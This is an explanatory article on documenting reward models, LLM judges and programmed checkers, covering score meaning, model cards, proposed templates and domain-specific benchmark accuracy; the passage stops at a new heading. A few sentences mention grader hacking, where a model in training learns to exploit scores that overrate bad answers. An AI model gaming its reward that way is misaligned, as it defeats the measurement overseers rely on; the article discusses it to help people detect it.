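# Documentation Standards for Reward Models and Automated Graders

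## What reward models, automated graders and datasheets are

An automated grader is a program that scores or compares the outputs of an AI system. Developers use graders because human judgement is slow and expensive. Training a language model can take thousands of rounds of updates, each with new answers to score, and even a routine test of a finished model may produce more text than a team could read. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of performance. The definition must be broad because the logic may be a few lines of code or a neural network with billions of parameters. The main kinds of grader are reward models, large language model (LLM) judges and programmed checkers.

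### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this technique in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

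To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number. The resulting model takes a prompt and one candidate answer and outputs the number, called the reward, without an explanation.

The training data consist of comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from head-to-head contests:

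P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose answer A gets 2.1 and answer B gets 1.0. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, which is the predicted probability that a person would choose A. One can test this prediction against people's actual choices. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5.

Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the answers people chose. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the labeler chose A in the example, the penalty is about 0.29. If the labeler chose B, it is about 1.39, and the next update narrows the gap between the scores.

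Adding 5 to both rewards gives A 7.1 and B 6.0, but the difference is still 1.1, the probability is still 0.75 and the penalty is unchanged. Training does not fix where zero lies, so a raw reward has no absolute meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also says that only the gap matters. OpenAI's researchers had to choose a zero themselves, so they shifted the rewards to make answers written by their labelers average 0.

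Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every answer to another would not change the penalty. A poem and a piece of tax advice that both score 2.1 therefore need not be equally good, even if the rewards are centred on their overall average. Gaps between rewards are also not directly comparable across reward models, because the scales differ arbitrarily. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) therefore divides each model's margins by the standard deviation of its rewards before comparing models.

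Some reward models produce scores with a more definite meaning. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that an answer will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of a chain of reasoning. A user who receives a score of 0.8 needs to know which kind of model produced it, because 0.8 could be a probability of correctness or a point on a scale with no fixed zero.

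### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions for grading. It needs no additional training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method and describes several ways to set up a judge.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets the instructions, the user's question and two answers. For MT-Bench, their set of 80 test questions, Zheng and colleagues instructed the judge to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail impartially. The judge had to give a short explanation first and then a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. In single-answer grading, the judge marks one answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical template, in which the judge reasons step by step and then gives one whole number from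 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together.

Comparing every pair of systems quickly becomes impractical as their number grows, since 10 systems make 45 pairings and 100 make 4,950. Scoring each answer on its own avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons if the judge model changes. Comparisons also have a limitation, as they show which answer is better but not whether either is good. Reward models use both methods, learning from comparisons and then scoring answers one at a time.

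Either setup can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. The test was tiny and the model is long out of date, so these rates don't indicate how current judges perform. But only the prompt changed between conditions, so naming the model behind a judge describes only part of the grader.

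Judges and reward models have since become harder to tell apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers generative reward models, which are trained specifically for grading but write a critique of the answer before scoring it. The team failed to build one from an ordinary chat model, then switched to a model that reasons before it responds.

### Programmed checkers

A programmed checker applies a rule in ordinary code. It takes the AI system's output, often with a reference answer, and usually returns pass or fail. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for outside developers, includes a very simple example, a string check that returns 1 if the output matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Developers can also write their own function, which takes the model's output and the test item and returns a number.

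Software is usually checked with unit tests, small programs that each verify one behaviour of the code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from problem reports in popular Python projects, uses them. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. A checker can also verify the result of an agent's actions. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the checker can look for the reservation in the database.

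Checkers are fast and cheap to run, and they normally give the same input the same score, but they still need documentation because they are rigid. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found that the checker rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that no one could reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model acts), the model scored 95%. The original score had badly understated the model's ability, though Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point difference came from the grading alone.

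A smaller problem is that a broken grader can give the same score as a worthless answer. Under OpenAI's rules, a custom function that crashes gives a grade of 0, and so does a model grader whose output is not a number. OpenAI is retiring the product these rules cover, but anyone who builds a grader has to decide what happens when it fails.

Developers often combine graders. A coding task might use unit tests for correctness and an LLM judge for code quality, with a formula to merge the results. The formula is also part of the grader, because the same code can pass under a weighted average but fail under a rule that every part must pass.

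### Training, evaluation and the people who rely on scores

Developers use scores mainly for training and evaluation. In training, the model produces answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is a reward model when quality is a matter of preference, and a checker when a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Lambert treats training with checkers, or "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", as a separate stage alongside RLHF. In evaluation, developers use the scores as a benchmark result or to help decide whether a new version of the model is better than the old one.

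The same grader can be used for evaluation and training, and OpenAI's guide offers its graders for both. Training places different demands on the grader because the model changes in response to the scores, whereas a model under evaluation stays fixed. If the grader overrates some kind of bad answer, a model in training can learn to produce more of them. OpenAI calls this grader hacking and suggests checking for it by looking for a model that scores well with the model grader but poorly with human experts.

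Many of the people who depend on graders did not build them. Microsoft offers its cloud customers several graders, including a text classifier, a numeric scorer and a measure of text similarity. Customers who fine-tune models by reinforcement learning on the same cloud must define a grader to guide the process, and even one who writes the grading prompt carefully may be relying on a judge model that another company trained. Readers of a benchmark table are further removed from the grader, and chatbot users are the furthest removed, since a reward model they have never heard of shapes much of the chatbot's manner. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that finished language models received heavy scrutiny, while developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

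### Datasheets and model cards

Engineers in other fields also depend on parts they did not make. An electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets for the data that developers use to train and test AI. The paper compared a flawed dataset to a faulty capacitor, whose effects spread through the whole circuit. One of its examples was a study of three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women reached 33%.

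A datasheet is a list of written answers to questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One question is whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wanted people to write the answers by hand, since a datasheet is meant to help creators notice problems as they write it, as well as help users choose a dataset. An early draft put the legal and ethical questions in their own section, but product teams tended to avoid it, so Gebru and colleagues spread the questions across the other sections. They also stated that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and that its writers cannot foresee every use.

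*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to trained models. A model card runs one or two pages and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers should name out-of-scope uses. If they turn a score into a decision, they should give the threshold and the reason for it. Most importantly, they should break results down by group and condition, because an average can hide a failure. In the sample card for a program that detects smiles in photos, a much larger share of the "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for other groups.

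Both proposals have more than 2,000 citations each, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), which also notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has adopted model cards. But *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) found a wide gap between the model card proposal and the cards that developers actually write.

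The other sample card by Mitchell and colleagues comes close to documenting a grader. It covers the toxicity scorer in Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that rates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. In the card's results, version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a toxicity score is hard to interpret without a version number. The intended uses listed in the card include helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments, and the card rules out fully automated moderation.

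A few years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers used Perspective API for a different purpose, to measure how toxic their own models' output was. This was standard procedure for the test they were using. The sample card includes warnings about identity terms and versions, but nothing on how the scorer performs on text written by a language model, because its writers did not have that use in mind.

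Existing forms of documentation tend not to cover graders fully. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that a datasheet covers a dataset and not the models that people test with it, and that the guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose systems. A grader's maker could fill in both forms honestly and still leave out the judge's prompt, what a score of 2.1 means, how crashes are treated, and what happens when another model trains against the score. A stranger would need more information than this to know when to rely on the grader.

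## What is disclosed about graders now, and the templates proposed

Little about reward models was public in 2023, so Lambert and colleagues proposed a list of questions for developers to answer about the data, the model and the optimization. Much more is public now, though disclosure is uneven.

### Reward model cards

Developers who release a reward model usually put it on Hugging Face with a model card. According to the *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*, the non-profit research institute Ai2 has released 70 saved versions of reward models together with RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. In June 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA went further by releasing its language model Nemotron 3 Ultra together with the reward model it had used for the RLHF stage.

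NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025) has one of the fuller model cards. The model takes a conversation, an answer and a principle chosen by the user, such as "correctness", and returns a number for how well the answer fulfils the principle. The card names the training data, 77,564 answers with written feedback from people. It also states that the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) but that NVIDIA trained it only on conversations of up to 8,000, which matters to anyone planning to grade long agent transcripts.

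The card also breaks accuracy down by domain on two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In both, the grader has to pick the better answer from a pair. A larger model that NVIDIA released two months later, NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM* (2025), has the same figures on its card, so a user can compare the two:

| Test and domain | 32B model, October 2025 | 235B model, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
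| RM-Bench: chat | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| RM-Bench: code | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| RM-Bench: safety | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| RM-Bench: overall | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 85.7% | 91.1% |
| JudgeBench: code | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| JudgeBench: overall | 81.4% | 87.4% |

The larger model scores higher overall on both tests but about four points lower on chat in RM-Bench, so someone choosing a grader for chat answers by overall score might pick the wrong one. Code is the smaller model's worst domain on RM-Bench and its best on JudgeBench, so a claim that a grader is "77% accurate on code" means little without the name of the test.

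The October card has no calibration data, although the model's output would make calibration easy to check. In the sample code, the model ends with a verdict of yes or no, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". A reward of 2 means that "Yes" was about 7.4 times as probable as "No", a probability of 0.88. If the model is well calibrated, about 88% of the answers with that reward fulfil the principle. NVIDIA describes the output only as a number that is higher when the answer fulfils the principle better. It also doesn't say when the grader should decline to give a verdict. The card refers readers to separate "subcards" on explainability, bias, safety and security, and privacy for known problems.

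NVIDIA's cards also differ in how well they explain the score. *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2025) includes a warning that users cannot compare scores between answers to different prompts. This is the floating zero problem, which few users would guess from the number alone. The October card keeps only the statement that a higher score is better for the same prompt.

NVIDIA's (2026) card for the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model defines its scales clearly. Each answer gets a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and each pair of answers gets a ranking from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"). The ranking scale has no midpoint, so the grader must favor one answer even if both are equally good. The card includes no calibration figures and no rule for abstention.

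The same card lists ten supported languages. Its table of post-training data has 8.6 million English samples, 138,000 for each of eight other languages, and no row for the tenth, Brazilian Portuguese. *EvalCards* warns against reading such lists as evidence, since a developer may "support" a language in which nobody has systematically tested the model. The card describes its evaluation data only as a mix of standard benchmarks and test suites for reward modelling, so a user who wants to grade Hindi answers can't tell from that description whether any of the tests were in Hindi.

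An accuracy figure is also less reliable if test questions appear in the training data. The AI developer Skywork found that 4,957 pairs in its 2024 preference dataset overlapped substantially with prompts in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It removed them, released the cleaned data as version 0.2 and explained this at the top of the model card. The disclosure also helps readers of Ai2's card, which lists version 0.2 among its training data, because they can tell that Ai2 used the cleaned version.

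Skywork later trained a second series on 26 million preference pairs and reports its scores on seven benchmarks. A blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, hypothesizes that these training data also overlap with the benchmarks, since nearly all of the benchmarks use prompts that were already public. The post's author appears to work on NVIDIA's competing reward models. A statement from Skywork on how it checked for overlap would help settle this, and its earlier card shows that such a statement can be short. *RewardEval*, which seems to be the RewardBench 2 paper under another title, reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on its new human-written prompts than on RewardBench. Harder tasks could explain some of that drop, so it isn't a measure of contamination.

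A few cards discuss how far to trust individual scores. The reward model *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* produces the parameters of a normal distribution instead of a single number, so each score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. Its developers state on the card that rewards with low uncertainty are more reliable. Users then know which scores to prefer, but to judge calibration they also need to know how often a score with a given uncertainty is right.

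### How developers report the scores of finished models

Most people see a grader's work second-hand, as a benchmark score in a launch post or a system card (the long report a laboratory publishes with a new model). In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 such results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with them. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both the model's developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied 0.0%.

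The audit also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them. This figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. Many of the fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an entry there. No benchmark filled the fields for a preregistration link and maintenance status, which few people would think to publish. A setting that a laboratory mentions only in a long PDF could also count as missing if the software that gathered the results missed it. The comparison between developers and outsiders is better evidence, although 180 cases is a small sample and the missing settings concern the model under test more than the grader.

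Missing details matter because scores with the same label can differ greatly. In one example from Reuel and colleagues, the model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro according to one source and 12.0% according to another. The example does not give the cause, but the sources may have used different prompts, output limits, or code for extracting the answer from the model's text. That code is part of the grader. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organization, the results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold.

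*EvalCards* reports difficulty in summarizing the published evaluations of three models. The easiest was OLMo 2, which Ai2 develops with an emphasis on openness, but finding out which metric Ai2 had used still often required searching through cited papers and benchmark websites. The model's safety result was a single average over six datasets, which doesn't show whether it did badly on any particular risk.

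### LLJ Cards

Several groups have proposed templates to make reporting more consistent, and one is specifically for LLM judges. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 questions on five cards for people who use LLM judges ("LLJs"). It organizes the questions around a theory of measurement that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for researchers quantifying abstract concepts such as democracy.

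The theory describes four successive levels. For example, a hospital may want to know whether an AI system writes good summaries of patients' notes. People mean different things by "good summary", and the full range of meanings is the background concept. The hospital has to choose one definition, such as that a summary includes every current diagnosis and medication and contains no errors, and this is the systematized concept. Next it needs an indicator, a procedure for scoring cases, such as an LLM judge with its prompt. The final level is the scores, such as 4 out of 5 for a particular summary.

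A measurement is valid if one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the definition. Validity can fail at any step. The definition might leave out allergies, the prompt might express the definition badly, or the judge might give high marks to fluent writing whatever the prompt asks for. Developers typically check a judge by comparing its scores with a reference, often human scores, which would catch a judge that overvalues fluency. But if the doctors providing the human scores use a form that also leaves out allergies, their scores will agree with the judge's and the comparison will not reveal the omission. This is why Chehbouni and colleagues treat agreement as only one aspect of validity. Their cards start from the systematized concept and leave the background concept aside.

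The first card, on context, has nine questions about the setting, the task, the cases the judge will score and the people involved. A summary that informs medical decisions needs stricter standards than a summary of book reviews, so the writer should state where the system will operate and what could go wrong there. Another question is whether the cases were collected for a different purpose. Star ratings, for example, make poor reference labels for the opinions in a product review, because a reviewer may like some features and dislike others. The card also includes a question about the background of the judge's users, which few technical reports would cover. Chehbouni and colleagues justify this question with a study of social media posts in which people familiar with gang-related activity strongly disagreed with graduate students about the labels.

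Nine more questions deal with the evaluation criteria. They cover the definition, how the writer chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. One is whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. The example given is researchers who give language models psychological tests designed for humans and draw conclusions from the answers without first asking whether the concepts apply to a language model.

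The prototyping card treats building a judge like a pilot study. The writer describes the test set, which should contain both a random sample and difficult cases, and lists the models, prompts and settings tried. The writer also reports whether the results led to changes in the criteria and how they decided to stop. Reporting the failed attempts helps readers interpret the best result. Suppose 20 prompts would each agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If someone tries them all on 100 labelled answers, the best one could easily reach 85% by luck, and a reader who sees only that result will overestimate that prompt.

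The pipeline card comes closest to a specification of the grader. Its ten questions cover the model's family, version, size and date of access, the sampling settings, the final prompt, the cost, and the steps that turn the judge's output into a score. They also cover whether the judge is used alone, in a panel of models or together with people. Existing papers often omit these details. Some refer to the judge only as "ChatGPT", which could mean many different models, and providers may change or withdraw a model without notice.

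The last card has eight questions about the evaluation of the judge itself. The writer states the metrics and baselines, breaks results down by group where appropriate, lists limitations and maintenance plans, and considers what harm could follow if the scores are wrong or people act on them.

None of the 45 questions mentions calibration or abstention. Two questions on the prototyping card ask whether the writer has tested the judge for validity and for reliability (whether it gives consistent results), and another on the evaluation card asks about the validity of the scores. A writer could report calibration there, but could also answer every question truthfully without ever having measured it. The question on how the final score is computed is even closer to calibration. Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate it with a judge that chooses between two answers by producing "1" or "2". If the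 model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other words, rescaling these two to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The question covers how the writer got the 0.75, but not whether the first answer is the better one in about 75% of such cases. The question about human involvement is the closest to abstention, but it doesn't cover when the judge should pass a case to a person.

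Chehbouni and colleagues built the cards from a review of the literature on summarization, safety training and data labelling, and they caution that other uses may need something different. They report no trial in which people filled in the cards or used them to make decisions, so it is unclear whether people would answer all 45 questions or whether readers would benefit.

LLJ Cards also differ in a more basic way from documentation that a maker publishes with a grader, because each card describes one use of a judge and is filled in by the person using it. This follows from the theory, in which validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context and not to the test itself. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize researchers who assume that a judge validated in one study will work in another. If they are right, no maker can certify a grader as valid for other people's purposes.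 A maker can still publish the conditions and results of its own tests, and users can compare those conditions with their own, but they would also need to do some checking themselves.

### Templates for evaluations and benchmarks

The other main templates document an evaluation or a benchmark, with the grader as one entry at most. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, covers graders in the most detail. It has 27 questions under five headings, covering who made an evaluation, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. It distinguishes several types of judge, including human experts, programs that run code, reward models and general language models. If the judge is a model, writers using the template are expected to name the model and report the prompting strategy, the temperature and the judge's measured agreement with other judges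 or with people. The template also lists calibration, but as a property to measure in the model under test.

Bordes and colleagues' sample factsheet for MT-Bench shows how much a short entry can leave out. It names GPT-4 as the judge, reports 80% agreement with people, notes that the evaluators swapped the order of answers to control for position bias, and rules out use for safety assessment. But it omits the version of GPT-4, the prompt and the temperature, although the paper asks for the last two elsewhere. It also wrongly describes MT-Bench as a continuous arena with regular updates. That description fits Chatbot Arena, a separate website where people vote on answers, while MT-Bench is a fixed set of questions. Someone other than the benchmark's makers wrote the factsheet, and a template alone does not catch such mistakes.

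*EvalCards* instead proposes a short form, on the grounds that developers won't complete long ones and most readers won't finish them. A card lists the modalities and languages tested, then each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. It has no entry for the grader. The sample card for OLMo 2 reports a score of 29.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of another model. The score is a win rate, so it depends on which LLM is the judge, but the card does not name it. The card's writer could add the judge's name in a footnote.

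In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues (2024) propose a template for documenting a benchmark's purpose, data, metrics, limitations and out-of-scope uses. They interviewed potential users and asked the creators of existing benchmarks to check the cards for accuracy, and both groups responded favourably. One sample card covers RealToxicityPrompts, the test on which OpenAI's researchers used Perspective API. The card names Perspective API as the source of the toxicity scores and lists heavy reliance on automated detection as a limitation. That warning is helpful, but the card doesn't give the version of Perspective API, and the scores are hard to interpret without it.

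Reuel and colleagues doubt that people will fill in another form, so their Evaluation Cards collect existing information automatically and show readers what is missing. The cards give the exact origin of each score, including the part of the benchmark and the metric. The research view also shows an LLM judge's configuration, if the source provided it. The underlying data format has a field for whether a scoring scale includes an "unknown" level, which comes close to abstention, but no field for how often the grader used that level. Results can include a confidence interval, which indicates how precisely the test measured a model's average score. This interval can be narrow even if the grader's individual verdicts are badly overconfident. Automatic collection also cannot recover information that nobody measured or published.

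The table compares what each template asks about the grader itself.

| Content | LLJ Cards | Eval Factsheets | *EvalCards* | Evaluation Cards | BenchmarkCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model, settings, full prompt | Judge type, model, prompting strategy, temperature | No | Judge configuration | Only within the entries on annotation or methods |
| Domain | Setting, task and cases | Of the evaluation | Languages and modalities of the tested model | Of the benchmark | Of the benchmark |
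| Agreement with people | Yes, as one possible test of validity | Yes | No | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Calibration | No | Only for the tested model | No | No | No |
| Abstention | No | No | No | Only whether the scale has an "unknown" level | No |
| Version | Yes, with date of access | Not separately | No | Of the evaluation software | No |
| Misuse | Harm from wrong scores or from acting on them | Limitations of the evaluation | No | Out-of-scope uses of the benchmark | Out-of-scope uses of the benchmark |

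### What the templates leave out

None of the five templates covers how often a grader is right at a given level of confidence, or on what share of cases it should decline to answer. Users have to decide whether to rely on individual scores, and average accuracy helps little with that. If users knew that the errors of a grader with 85% accuracy were concentrated among its least confident verdicts, they could have a person review only those.

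The templates also have no place to describe what happens when another model trains against the score. LLJ Cards have an entry for whether the judge is meant for training or evaluation, and suggest testing a judge used for training by measuring how well the trained model performs. They have no entry for how long a model can train against the score before it learns to exploit it. Reward Reports, an older proposal, covers systems that learn from rewards, and the newer Judge Datasheet covers tests of a judge that need no human labels. None of the five templates fully covers reward models, because none includes whether scores are comparable across prompts, which NVIDIA's 70B card explains in half a sentence.

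Some smaller projects do cover calibration. AuraOne's *judge-card* (2026), a small software package, provides a format for disclosing a judge's prompts, calibration results, known biases and recommended uses, though its included examples are synthetic. Potato, a text-labelling tool, can generate a "judge eval card" for users who have their own human labels. The card reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. It also shows whether the judge favours long answers more than people do and how often its verdict flips when the answers switch places. Potato includes these figures because, as its documentation explains, a judge can agree well with people overall and still be biased. Measuring the flips requires running the judge again with the answers swapped, but calculating the calibration error requires only human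 labels and the judge's verdicts with their stated confidence. A maker who already has these could add calibration to a model card with little extra work.

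## The domain a grader was tested on

A grader can be reliable on one kind of work and close to guessing on another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which cases it came from. Suppose a maker tests a grader on 900 pairs of chat answers and 100 pairs of maths answers, and it picks the better answer in 90% of the chat pairs and 55% of the maths pairs. The grader is correct on 810 + 55 = 865 of the 1,000 pairs, so the maker reports an accuracy of 86.5%.

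A tutoring company whose work is 80% maths and 20% chat should expect something quite different. To estimate its own figure, the company weights the accuracy in each domain by that domain's share of its work:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 90% = 62%

The maker's 86.5% is correct, but it reflects the mix of cases in the test, and few users have the same mix. If the maker publishes the two separate figures, users can recalculate the overall figure for their own mix. They also need the number of cases behind each figure, because with only 100 maths pairs, chance could easily have moved the 55% by 10 points in either direction. The company's real figure could therefore be anywhere from about 54% to 70%.

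### What a domain statement should contain

The domain statement in a grader's documentation describes the test cases. It should cover the type of task, the language, the length and difficulty of the answers, the models that wrote them, and whatever the testers left out. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for much of this in their cards for LLM judges, along with results that are not averaged together.

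*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes its test cases unusually well. The study tested whether an LLM judge could assess one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. The judge scored 3,560 interpretations, and trained raters scored 60 of them for comparison. Half of those 60 concerned remarks by the interviewer and half remarks by a teacher. The remarks ranged from 2 to 364 tokens, and 18 of the 60 were sentence fragments. Five named language models wrote 12 interpretations each. Someone who wants to grade interpretations of hour-long speeches can see that this study did not test the judge on anything similar. They can also see that 12 cases per model are too few to say much about how the judge treats any one model.

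Answer length needs its own entry because graders can mistake length for quality. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests judges on long research reports by AI systems. In one case, the judge DeepSeek-V3 favoured a report with diagrams, code blocks and a performance figure from a single blog over one a quarter as long that cited the official specification. The judge's deciding reasons all concerned structure. In about 63% of failures, by manual classification, the judge described the reports accurately but did not apply the rubric's standard. A test on one-sentence answers would be unlikely to reveal this weakness.

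### Six domains in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts came from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not been public before. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers. In five domains, each prompt comes with four answers, and the grader must score the only right one highest. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The grader should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

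The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average, and for a general language model used as a judge. Both date from 2025, so the differences between domains matter more here than the absolute scores.

| Domain | Prompts | What the grader has to find | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
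| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that rightly complies or refuses | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that is on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | All the right answers, ahead of all the wrong ones | 81.2% | 81.1% |
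| Average of the six | | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The Skywork model is 32 points better at spotting off-topic answers than at checking exact instructions. Its average score is almost five points higher than Gemini's, but the tutoring company should choose Gemini. If Focus is used to represent the company's chat work, the company can expect about 82% accuracy with the Skywork model and 88% with Gemini.

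The average also depends on how the domains are weighted and which ones are included. Malik and colleagues give each domain equal weight, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Weighting by the number of prompts would raise the Skywork model's average from 84.1% to about 88.7%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of instructions for LLM judges, leaves out Ties because it does not fit a set-up in which the judge picks one best answer. That decision is reasonable and the study states it openly, but it can change which grader looks best. Dropping Ties from Malik and colleagues' results moves another Skywork model, based on Qwen3-8B, from sixth place to third.

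A grader's accuracy also depends on how many answers it chooses from. The original *RewardBench* (2024), which covered chat, reasoning and safety, used pairs, so a grader could score 50% by guessing. With four answers, guessing yields 25%. A grader that picks the right answer from a pair 90% of the time must get three such comparisons right to find the best of four. If its errors were independent, it would succeed 73% of the time. Part of the 20-point drop between the two benchmarks may therefore come from the format, and readers need to know the number of answers per prompt to compare accuracy figures from different tests.

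A domain's name can also mislead. Malik and colleagues built Focus by having a language model alter each prompt slightly, then using answers to the altered prompt as off-topic answers to the original. A score of 98.4% shows that the grader can recognise an answer to the wrong question, but not that it can tell a good essay from a mediocre one. A user might assume the latter because Focus replaced a domain called Chat-Hard.

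Filtering removes other cases. For factuality, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two LLM judges agreed on whether it was accurate. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the answers that are hardest to check. Each maths question needed one right answer and three wrong ones from the available models, so the test could not include questions that every model solved or that none did. A user whose students ask mostly easy or mostly very hard questions therefore has cases of a kind that the test excluded.

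### Individual tastes, separate qualities and other languages

A grader with a high average on RewardBench 2 may not do as well on a similar task. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether graders can identify the answer that suits a particular person. The Skywork model from the table scored 66.6% on art and entertainment, 67.0% on lifestyle and personal development, and 71.9% on society and culture. No grader scored above 76% on any of these topics, including the best one, Gemini 3 Flash. A larger model was not always better. The 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 beat the 20-billion-parameter version on all three topics.

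One can also divide a grader's work by the qualities it should reward. *Probing Preference Representations*, by Wang, Huo and colleagues, introduces MRMBench, a set of six tasks that each cover one dimension of people's preferences. An ordinary ranking test shows which answer a grader chose, but not whether it might have chosen that answer for its accuracy or its politeness. MRMBench looks for information about each dimension in the reward model's internal representations, the numbers the network computes before producing a score. Reward models struggled to capture several dimensions at once. Results on MRMBench correlated strongly with the quality of language models after alignment, which suggests that the benchmark measures something useful. But a network can represent a quality without giving it much weight in the final score, so Wang and colleagues added a method for identifying which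 dimensions contributed to a particular reward. A user who cares more about accuracy than politeness would benefit from seeing both which qualities the model represents and which ones affect its scores.

The RewardBench 2 table does not include language. Malik and colleagues treat multilingual ability as a separate attribute and point to M-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests it. Users who grade answers in another language should look for results in that language or produce their own.

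### Which models wrote the answers

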